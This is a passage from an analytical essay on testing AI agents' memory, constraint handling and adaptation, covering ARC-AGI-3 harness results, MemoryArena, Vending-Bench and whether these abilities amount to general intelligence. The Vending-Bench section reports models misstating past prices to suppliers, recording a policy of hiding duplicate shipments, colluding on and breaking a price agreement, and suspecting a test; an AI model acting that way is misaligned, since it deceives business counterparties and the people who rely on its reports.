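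Agents sometimes learned the wrong lesson from completing a level. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but it was good enough for that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking targets and never recovered. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes another agent that won one level on a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the next by relying on the same theory. Both agents received feedback and carried a lesson forward, but they wrongly assumed that what had worked on one level would work throughout the game.

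### What the agent lost between moves

In the standard harness, the model is instructed that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. This applies only to the visible reply. Current models also reason privately before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. OpenAI's researchers noticed this in July while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes on them but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

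The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only 42 grids, while a single level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings to match ChatGPT and Codex, keeping private reasoning from one action to the next and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

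*When the harness decides success* (2026) offers an explanation of why such settings matter. An agent can always look at the current grid again, but it can't look back at a conclusion it drew from earlier grids, such as that a theory failed ten moves ago, unless the harness carries that conclusion forward. Without it, the agent may waste actions testing the same theory again.

Other researchers got much higher scores on the public games without changing the models' weights. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against the record of past moves and uses it to plan. Sol scored 95 percent this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called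 Retrodict, which must show that a proposed rule reproduces the recorded history before acting on that rule. Retrodict scored 99.9 percent for $654.

These results suggest that mid-2026 models could work out a game's rules when a harness made them keep good records and test their theories. They are weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar games, because anyone building a harness could study the public set first. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on that set by replaying human moves.

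### Astra with and without its reasoning

In September ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness left Astra to choose which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's features to compact long conversations and to preserve Astra's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize could not read. ARC Prize tried six settings for how much Astra reasons before acting.

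| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference. In the standard harness it made a large difference, but Astra did better with no private reasoning than at the low setting. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at the low setting it does some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

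The bottom row is also puzzling because the adapter added 61.5 points with effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction might account for much of that gain, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives scores with only one of the two features switched on.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that a widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent uses scores from two different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the title overstates it. On the semi-private games with the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Keeping its reasoning raised Sol's score only to 38.3 percent, on easier games. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9 percent, but the adapter's features would not have brought the previous model close to that score.

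GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio reported in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives this and other scores from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table compares them with the earlier scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

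| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

### A fair test or an artificial handicap

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every provider's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also worries about crediting a model with engineers' work. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games and tested them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had evidently built in a strategy that suited some games and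 not others.

OpenAI objects that its models learned during training to rely on private reasoning that stays available, as it does in OpenAI's products, so discarding it handicaps the model in a way that users of those products don't. The human tests strengthen this objection. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information, which may be true of the games, but the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The worry about engineers barely applies to the adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategy for these games.

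A provider's choices also affect where the model ends and the harness begins. Under the rules in ARC Prize's paper, a model may use any tools that run out of sight on the provider's servers, and the paper predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will end up there. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of them. If a provider stored a model's reasoning on its servers and reused it automatically, testers using the standard harness might not be able to tell.

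The adapter score seems the better guide to whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unknown game. The standard score is more useful for judging memory across sessions, because the model has to decide what to write down before its private thinking disappears. A travel assistant that resumes work on Monday with only Friday's notes is in much the same position. Astra's standard score was almost 30 points lower than its adapter score, so even a model that can learn every game does not reliably record what it will need.

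### Notes in a private shorthand

ARC Prize nevertheless found Astra's visible notes more precise and more compact than similar notes it had seen from other models. In one game, Astra planned a series of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a game with a moving character, Astra recorded the turn, the character's position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing.

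Precise predictions should make mistakes easier to catch. If Astra expects the character at column 24 and the next grid shows it at column 25, something in its rules must be wrong. Opus's theory that clicking teleported the character made less precise predictions, and an easy level did not show that it was wrong.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

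With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that frontier models generally act about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even once they could win.

This is strong evidence of learning from little experience, but Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. The human baseline is also less certain on late levels that few people reached. For example, only two people finished the last level of the public game bp35, and under ARC Prize's rule the slower of them would presumably set the baseline.

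Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key unknown is how robust that ability is, and he expects Astra to have problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### Learning through files alone

The ARC Prize competition is a harder test for the software, because entries must run without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with a score of 72.56 percent. Nobody claimed the $700,000 prize that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers to the first eligible agent to score 100 percent.

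*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the 25 public games. The entry used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on one graphics card, and had nine hours to play. The agent tried a few actions at a time to test a theory about the game. It saved confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs in files, and reread them after its context window filled and the harness started a new one.

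None of this changed the model's weights. Frieder used reinforcement learning to train weights for one of the selected entries, but not on the test games. Everything the agent learned about a particular game was in its context or its files.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an agent can adapt to feedback with frozen weights. However, these games suit notes especially well because they run as programs, so someone can write down their rules exactly. The result is little evidence that notes can capture the judgement a travel manager can't fully explain. Frieder also attributes the score to many design, training and engineering choices working together, so the files alone don't account for it.

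### Short games in a closed world

The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each level has a fixed goal, and the game signals when the player reaches it. A travel assistant, by contrast, works with fares that change overnight and travellers who change their minds, and may not find out for weeks whether a booking was a good one.

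ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. After Astra's result, it repeated its warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 puzzle games test only a small part of that ability.

Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. It noticed that Gemini 3 matched the numbers in their grids to the correct colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. Most of the new games are secret and unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful, but some of the models' skill could still have come from practice on similar puzzles.

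ARC-AGI-3's main limitation as a test of memory across sessions is that it scores each game separately. An agent benefits from remembering level 2 when it reaches level 5, but its score does not depend on remembering anything from one game to the next, or a week later. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests this kind of memory by having agents return to the puzzles repeatedly and comparing them with copies whose memory has been wiped. On ARC-AGI-3 games it had seen before, Kimi K3.1 Pro spent 13 percent less than an agent that started afresh, but on games it had not seen, it spent no less.

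## Tests that need all three abilities at once

An agent can pass separate tests of memory, constraint handling and adaptation and still fail a job that needs all three. The travel assistant might recall which passport the engineer holds when asked, solve a scheduling puzzle and stop offering 40-minute connections after a complaint. But it might never open the note about her passport while it compares a dozen fares against the budget.

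Requiring all three abilities at once lowers an agent's success rate even if the abilities don't affect one another, just as adding conditions to a list does. If each ability works on 90 percent of trips and failures are independent, all three will work on about 73 percent. A much lower success rate would suggest that the abilities interfere with one another, for instance because a long list of conditions makes the agent less likely to act on an old correction.

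### Planning for one traveller after another

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 701 tasks. Each task is a chain of about seven subtasks in separate sessions, and the average task takes 57 actions. An agent may have to buy six products that work together, narrow down a web search as new conditions arrive, derive a result from a research paper step by step, or plan a group trip.

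The travel tasks extend TravelPlanner. One traveller's itinerary is already fixed, and five to eight others join one at a time. Each needs a plan with 30 slots for meals, hotels and sights. Newcomers may ask to join someone for dinner, or want a hotel rated higher than someone else's. These requests can form chains up to four links long, and only one solution satisfies them all.

In one example, Jasmine wants a breakfast rated higher than Rebecca's lunch two days into the trip and priced within 10 percent of it. Rebecca's lunch cost $48 and was rated 2.9, so the breakfast must cost between $43.20 and $52.80. An agent using the memory system Letta retrieved a short summary with these details and chose a suitable $45 restaurant. An agent with the full history in its context chose one that cost $19. In another example, the agent using Letta failed. Its summary left out the trip's date and starting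 point, and it searched for flights from the wrong city.

The table shows results for the travel tasks. A group counts as correct only if every member's plan is correct.

| Model | Memory | Conditions met | Plans correct | Groups correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 89% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Similarity search | 42% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Letta | 15% | 0% | 0% |
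| GPT-5 mini | Full history | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Similarity search | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Letta | 35% | 0% | 0% |

For Sonnet with its full history, the share of conditions met is more informative than the zeros in the last column. If 20 percent of plans are correct and failures are independent, all five plans for a group of new travellers will be correct about once in 3,000 groups. There were only 270 groups, so a zero was likely.

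With the full history, the stronger model met far more conditions than GPT-5 mini. With the search it did no better, and with Letta it did much worse. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, as He and colleagues report, but the gap between them was much larger with the stronger model. A better model evidently cannot make up for information that its memory system fails to supply. Changing the memory system also did little for a weak model. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B earned only 2.6 to 4.0 percent partial credit on the same travel tasks, whichever memory it used.

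Two further experiments help separate forgetting from failing to use remembered information. In the first, agents had the full history but still met only 48 percent of conditions that did not depend on earlier ones, and 15 percent of those at the end of a four-link chain of dependent conditions. These figures count only cases where the agent had met the earlier conditions in the chain, so the decline isn't just the result of earlier mistakes.

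In the second experiment, He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short summaries of how to reach them. The rate of complete success rose from 26 to 42 percent in mathematics but only from 0 to 5 percent in travel planning. Better memory would therefore help, but most of the travel-planning failures had some other cause.

In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their company's memory product with three alternatives, using the same agent for all four. The agent completed none of 30 travel groups with any of them. Their product did best in physics, with 12 of 20 problems solved against 9 for the full history, a difference that could easily be chance. They caution that replacing a memory system changes what the agent saves, how it searches and how long its prompts become, so a higher score can't be attributed to any one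 of these changes.

All of these models are well behind the flagship models of late 2026, which appear to have no published MemoryArena scores, so the results are better evidence of why agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

### How far recall scores predict success

A high recall score does not imply a high score on tasks that need all three abilities. A model that searches the raw history can answer about 94 percent of LoCoMo's questions, but GPT-5 mini with a similar kind of search completed an average of only 20 percent of MemoryArena tasks across the five subjects. The models and search methods differ, so the size of the gap is approximate.

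Recall scores may be somewhat better at predicting which memory system will do best. Mem0 does worse than a good search of the raw history on LoCoMo and worse than similarity search on MemoryArena, where it averaged 13 percent. But on the web-search tasks, whose histories often exceed 120,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini completed 24 percent with Mem0 and only 6 percent with its full history. A test with short conversations would not show that advantage.

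EvolMem compares how well a small number of models, rather than memory systems, recall information and act on it unprompted. Gemini 3 Pro was far better than GPT-5.1 at following a user's established pattern but worse at retrieving facts, scoring 58 percent against 76. In Shen and colleagues' results, the two models with the lowest retrieval scores had the highest scores for following the pattern. The sample is too small to show that good recall does harm, but it suggests that testing recall is a poor substitute for testing what an agent does.

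No study appears to have given a large set of agents both kinds of test and calculated the correlation. Until one does, a low recall score is a useful warning that a travel assistant may fail, since it can't obey a passport restriction it has forgotten. A high score mostly rules out forgetting, but the assistant could still fail for other reasons.

### A simulated year in business

Long simulated jobs test whether an agent can keep working sensibly for thousands of steps. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent operated one vending machine, and each run used more than 20 million tokens. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not. It could not restock the machine, decided to close the business and then sent emails protesting the fees it was still being charged. Such breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the context window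 filled up, so lost text does not fully explain them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, starts an agent with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the vending machine stocked. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

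*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the set-up, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, after which the harness removes older text. The year-long run is technically one session, but the agent sees only about a thousandth of it at a time. It must use the notes and reminders that the harness provides, so the job requires much the same ability as remembering across sessions. The agent must also balance cash, stock and delivery times, and learn from sales which products and prices work.

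The table gives average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September.

| Model | Final balance | Share of Astra's balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 35% |
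| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.2% |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than measuring how people did at the job, so it is a rough guide to human performance.

A year of simulated trading measures much more than the three abilities. According to Andon Labs, the best models use tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. A model with an excellent memory could still earn little because it bargains badly. Something like this may have happened to Claude Fable 5.2, which placed 12th in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model suspected it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's closure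 as a trick, bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices.

The transcripts also show that memory failures are hard to identify from behaviour alone. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged those lower amounts. Someone who saw only the email could not have known whether the model was lying or had misremembered. Grok 4.7 used its memory well when it recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, although the policy was dishonest.

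Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in the version where models compete, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The final balance does not show whether the model forgot the agreement or chose to break it.

*AutoVend* (2026) makes the job harder by having the agent supply several machines from one warehouse and pay for each restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. Comparing agents with a simple program shows how much of a score requires more than steady bookkeeping.

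### Agents in real businesses

Real customers and suppliers are less predictable than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each invented and ran five online businesses, and all 15 businesses lost money. Each had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email, and no human was allowed to help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

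| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten every model, so the ranking is very weak evidence of ability. Many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and Andon Labs gives no human results for comparison. The experiment does show that a model can score high in a simulated business without making quick profits in a real one.

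Other field evidence consists mainly of news stories. Futurism describes an agent that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The same page summarises a September visit to an AI-run shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

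An agent that gives away its stock has failed to keep to a rule under pressure, a failure that would also matter in a travel assistant dealing with persistent colleagues. But journalists are more likely to report strange incidents than a month of uneventful restocking, so these stories can't show how common such failures are. There appears to be no published study that follows agents in ordinary workplaces for weeks and compares them with copies whose memory has been removed.

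### Eight versions of the travel test

A company could separate the causes of failure with a factorial design, which tests every combination of memory, constraints and feedback. With two levels of each, there are eight conditions.

In each condition, the assistant works on 100 jobs. During the first session of a job, the engineer mentions her passport while discussing something else. The assistant then books several practice trips in separate sessions, and then a final trip. It passes if its first booking for the final trip meets every requirement.

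- **Memory:** the harness either keeps the assistant's files between sessions or deletes them.
- **Constraints:** the final trip has either 3 conditions or 12. The passport rule is among them in both cases and the others are in the request, so the assistant has no more to remember when there are 12.
- **Feedback:** after each practice trip, the traveller either explains what was wrong, such as a connection that was too short, or simply thanks the assistant. The final trip offers a tempting flight with the same fault.

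The following pass rates are invented for illustration.

| Memory | Constraints | Feedback withheld | Feedback given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Few | 40% | 40% |
| Off | Many | 20% | 20% |
| On | Few | 60% | 80% |
| On | Many | 30% | 30% |

The four conditions with memory average 50 percent and the four without it average 30, so memory adds 20 points on average. The same comparison shows that having many constraints lowers the score by 30 points (25 against 55) and that feedback raises it by 5 (42.5 against 37.5).

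The average for feedback is misleading because feedback adds 20 points when memory is on and constraints are few, and nothing in the other three cases. It should add nothing when memory is off, because the correction came in an earlier session. If it did help there, the harness may have failed to delete something.

In the more interesting result, feedback stops helping when there are many constraints, even with memory on. A separate test of feedback on easy trips would not have shown this. The assistant may have saved the lesson but not opened the note, or read the note but lost track of it among 12 conditions. The tester can check by putting the lesson directly into the final request, much as MemoryArena supplied the correct earlier results. If the pass rate then rises, the assistant was probably failing to save or retrieve the lesson.

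Without feedback, memory adds 20 points to the pass rate when there are few constraints and 10 when there are many, but it multiplies the pass rate by 1.5 in both cases. The smaller gain in points doesn't show that memory works less well on hard trips, because an agent has to meet every constraint to pass, and extra constraints therefore shrink all differences in points. The benefit of feedback, however, disappears on hard trips in both points and ratios.

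Such a test has to be large. With 100 jobs per condition, the 20-point gain from feedback has a margin of error of about 12 points. Feedback brings no gain when there are many constraints, and the 20-point difference between these two results has a margin of about 18 points, so it would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The eight conditions require 800 jobs. If each job cost as much as a year of Vending-Bench 2, which is $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, the test would cost between $83,000 and $648,000. A travel job should be much cheaper, but the cost of Vending-Bench 2 helps explain why Andon Labs averages only five or six runs per model.

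### Missing controls and changing products

Published tests include some of these controls. Continual Learning Bench compares each system with a copy that has no stored experience, Continual Learning Exam varies how much feedback agents get, and ZebraLogic varies the size of the puzzle. MemoryArena swaps memory systems and reports how scores fall along a chain of conditions, but its main results don't include an agent without memory, and it doesn't withhold feedback. Vending-Bench 2 varies only the model. No published test appears to combine all three controls, so nobody knows whether the pattern in the invented table is common.

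Applying any of these results to a deployed product is harder still, because companies can change the model, the memory system or the harness without telling users, and any of these can greatly affect performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 36 points at maximum effort. The service that runs a model can also affect the result. Aigazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking earned more on Vending-Bench through its developer's service than through another company's. Zhan and colleagues identify their model only as a "requested" alias, which is sensible because a provider may change which version a name refers to.

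A company testing its own travel assistant should therefore run the eight conditions in random order over the same days. If it ran all the trips without memory one week and all the trips with memory the next, an update to the assistant over the weekend could look like an effect of memory. It should also repeat some of the first trips at the end to check whether the assistant changed during the test.

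## Whether the three abilities together are sufficient

An agent that did well on the combined travel test would have all three abilities, at least when booking trips. Nobody prominent has argued that this would make it generally intelligent, but existing definitions supply the parts of a fairly strong argument:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can acquire any skill that a person can acquire.
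2. Acquiring a skill takes nothing more than retaining experience, reasoning under constraints and correcting oneself by results.
3. A system with memory across sessions, constraint handling and adaptation to feedback can do all of these.
4. Such a system can therefore acquire any skill a person can, so it is generally intelligent.

The argument fits many everyday cases. Someone learning to bake bread, for example, remembers that the last loaf was dense, works within the limits of the oven and the time available, and changes the recipe after tasting the result.

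The opening premise resembles ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but ARC Prize also requires the system to learn as efficiently as a human. Without that condition, a system that took a thousand years to learn to drive would qualify. The premise also defines general intelligence by what a system could learn rather than what it can already do. A healthy newborn can acquire almost any human skill but would score close to zero on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which require the abilities of a well-educated adult. A system that could quickly acquire any human skill would soon pass those tests too, so this difference matters less than it seems.

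The next premise is that acquiring a skill takes "nothing more than" the three abilities. Acquiring a skill plausibly takes all three, but that would make them necessary, not sufficient. Bread, for example, takes flour, water and yeast, but it also takes an oven. The remaining premise doesn't specify how widely the system has to apply its abilities, and an ordinary piece of software shows why that matters.

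### A rota program with all three abilities

Suppose a hospital uses a program to schedule its nurses' shifts. A database stores their qualifications, leave and past shifts. A constraint solver finds a rota in which every shift has a senior nurse, nobody works a morning after a night, and nobody exceeds 40 hours a week. The nurses rate each rota from 1 to 5. If rotas with split weekends get low ratings, the program raises its penalty for split weekends, and later rotas contain fewer of them.

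This program meets all three definitions. A leave request from March changes the rota for June, the solver satisfies every condition at once, and the ratings lead to a lasting improvement in the rotas. Ablation would confirm that each part matters, because removing the database, the solver or the learning rule would make the rotas worse. But the program can't plan a staff party for the same nurses. It can't even use a note saying that one nurse must not work with her ex-husband, unless a programmer adds a field for it.

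The three abilities are therefore not sufficient as they stand. A competent programmer could write the rota program in a few weeks, so defenders of the three criteria can't reply that nobody could build it, as defenders of the Turing test could reply to Ned Block's look-up tree.

Requiring the three abilities across all domains would exclude the rota program, but it would also implicitly add language, general knowledge and common sense to the criterion. To handle constraints in any domain, a system has to find out what they are, which may mean reading a note about an ex-husband and understanding why it matters.

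Some people think breadth alone is enough. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had already achieved generality. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose even though it was far slower than its successors. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that earlier AI systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, whereas language models opened up a vast range of purposes.

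Breadth and the three abilities can occur separately:

| | Without the three abilities | With the three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Pocket calculator | Rota program |
| **Broad** | Chatbot of 2023 | Agent that can learn almost any job |

Breadth accounts for the difference between the rota program and the agent in the bottom row, so it is most of what makes a system general, but not all. The 2023 chatbot could discuss nursing, baking and tax law, but a year in any of these jobs would not have made it better at the job.

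The repaired criterion also has little practical use, because a tester who had checked the three abilities in every domain would already know whether the system was generally intelligent. It would be more useful for the tester to draw unfamiliar domains at random from a list after the developers had finished the system. If the system passed in all of 60 such domains, the tester could be 95 percent confident that it would pass in at least 95 percent of the domains on the list, though the result would still depend on who wrote the list.

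### What the three abilities leave out

Rival accounts of general intelligence include perception, exploration, choice of goals, transfer and understanding other minds. Someone who thinks the three abilities are sufficient could argue that the items on this list are those same three abilities under other names. This argument is fairly convincing for exploration, less so for transfer and understanding other minds, and weak for perception and choice of goals.

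Exploration means acting in order to learn something. The rota program doesn't explore. If it predicts that nurses will dislike twelve-hour shifts, it never schedules one, so it gets no evidence that they would prefer them. But a good planner can choose actions for the information they provide, as when a player uses five moves to find out what the keys do. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent that maximises its expected total reward explores whenever it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by exploring. Exploration is then a kind of planning, provided the system keeps track of what is uncertain.

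Transfer is the use of a lesson in a new kind of task. Adaptation could include it if improvements had to extend to unfamiliar cases, but that would be a stronger criterion than the original. Experience at OpenAI suggests that stored lessons and the ability to generalise are different. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that staff spent much of 2026 writing "skills", instructions that showed models how OpenAI does things. He says several of these now make GPT-6 Astra perform worse, because it generalises better than the instructions do. Brockman gives no measurements, but this is plausibly a case of an agent that does better with fewer stored lessons.

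Understanding other minds means working out what people believe, want and feel. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 2 percent of their score, and GPT-5 received the full 2 percent. A system could perhaps learn this ability from feedback, but feedback from people is often hard to interpret without it. If a traveller responds to a 40-minute connection with "fine, I suppose", an assistant that records her as satisfied will learn the wrong lesson. Some understanding of people therefore has to come before adaptation to their feedback, at least when the feedback is not simply a rating.

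Perception is harder to reduce to the three abilities. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do so with new photographs. They argue that such success does not imply abstract or flexible reasoning. The experiment also shows that feedback can teach an animal to use its eyesight in a new way, but the pigeons could already see. A system that receives only text cannot acquire vision by remembering and correcting its answers.

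However, general intelligence may not need perception. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does not need a body. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Hawking's example supports separating intelligence from movement, but it offers little evidence about perception because he could see and hear.

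The clearest omission from the three abilities is choosing goals. Constraint handling needs someone to specify which conditions count, and feedback improves behaviour only relative to some standard. A system with the three abilities can choose intermediate goals, such as finding a cheaper hotel to pay for a direct flight, but the abilities don't supply a final goal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider the lack of persistent goals a central failing of current systems. Chen and his co-authors reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that answers accurately only when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on the Daily Nous article, objects that this barely addresses the idea that a *generally* intelligent system must form new goals in new situations. An oracle seems to have great knowledge, but it is less clear that it could run a hospital ward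 when something unexpected happened.

### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

If general intelligence has many parts, a system could be excellent at most of them and hopeless at one. An ordinary average hides this. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average that Hendrycks and colleagues use with a generalised mean:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

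Each s is a score between 0 and 1 on one of n abilities. The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, M is the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, M is defined as the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest scores, and as p goes to minus infinity, M approaches the lowest score.

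Suppose travel assistant A scores 90 percent on planning and 10 percent on memory, while B scores 50 percent on both.

| Exponent p | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30% | 50% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18% | 50% |
| Towards −∞ (lowest score) | 10% | 50% |

For p = 0.5, A's score is [(√0.9 + √0.1)/2]² = 0.4. Fourati averages M(p) over all exponents p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-adjusted score, which is 50 percent for B and about 31.5 percent for A.

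Fourati applied this to the first version of GPT-5's ten component scores, which averaged 58 percent (the later version averages 57). GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and its other nine scores averaged 64 percent. For any positive p, if one of ten scores is zero, the overall mean is 0.9^(1/p) times the mean of the other nine. That factor is 0.9 when p = 1, 0.81 when p = 0.5 and 0.35 when p = 0.1. When p is zero or negative, a single zero makes the overall mean zero.

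Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth so that the formula can be computed. This makes little difference to the outcome. GPT-5 averages about 46 percent over the positive exponents and about 1 percent over the negative ones, for an overall score of about 24 percent. GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 percent.

Fourati argues for a strict measure because abilities depend on one another. In people, limited working memory holds back reasoning, and in engineering the weakest component often limits the whole system. The travel assistant example supports a strict measure for a similar reason. If every booking needs memory, planning and adaptation, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances that each one succeeds, and an assistant that forgets the passport fails however well it plans. The geometric mean suits such tasks because it also depends on the product.

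Many tasks don't need every ability, though. A deaf adult with full marks on the other nine components would score zero on auditory processing. Their ordinary average would be 90 percent, but their coherence-adjusted score would be about 38 percent. A measure that gives this result can't be a good guide to whether someone is generally intelligent. H.M.'s score would fall by a similar amount because of his amnesia.

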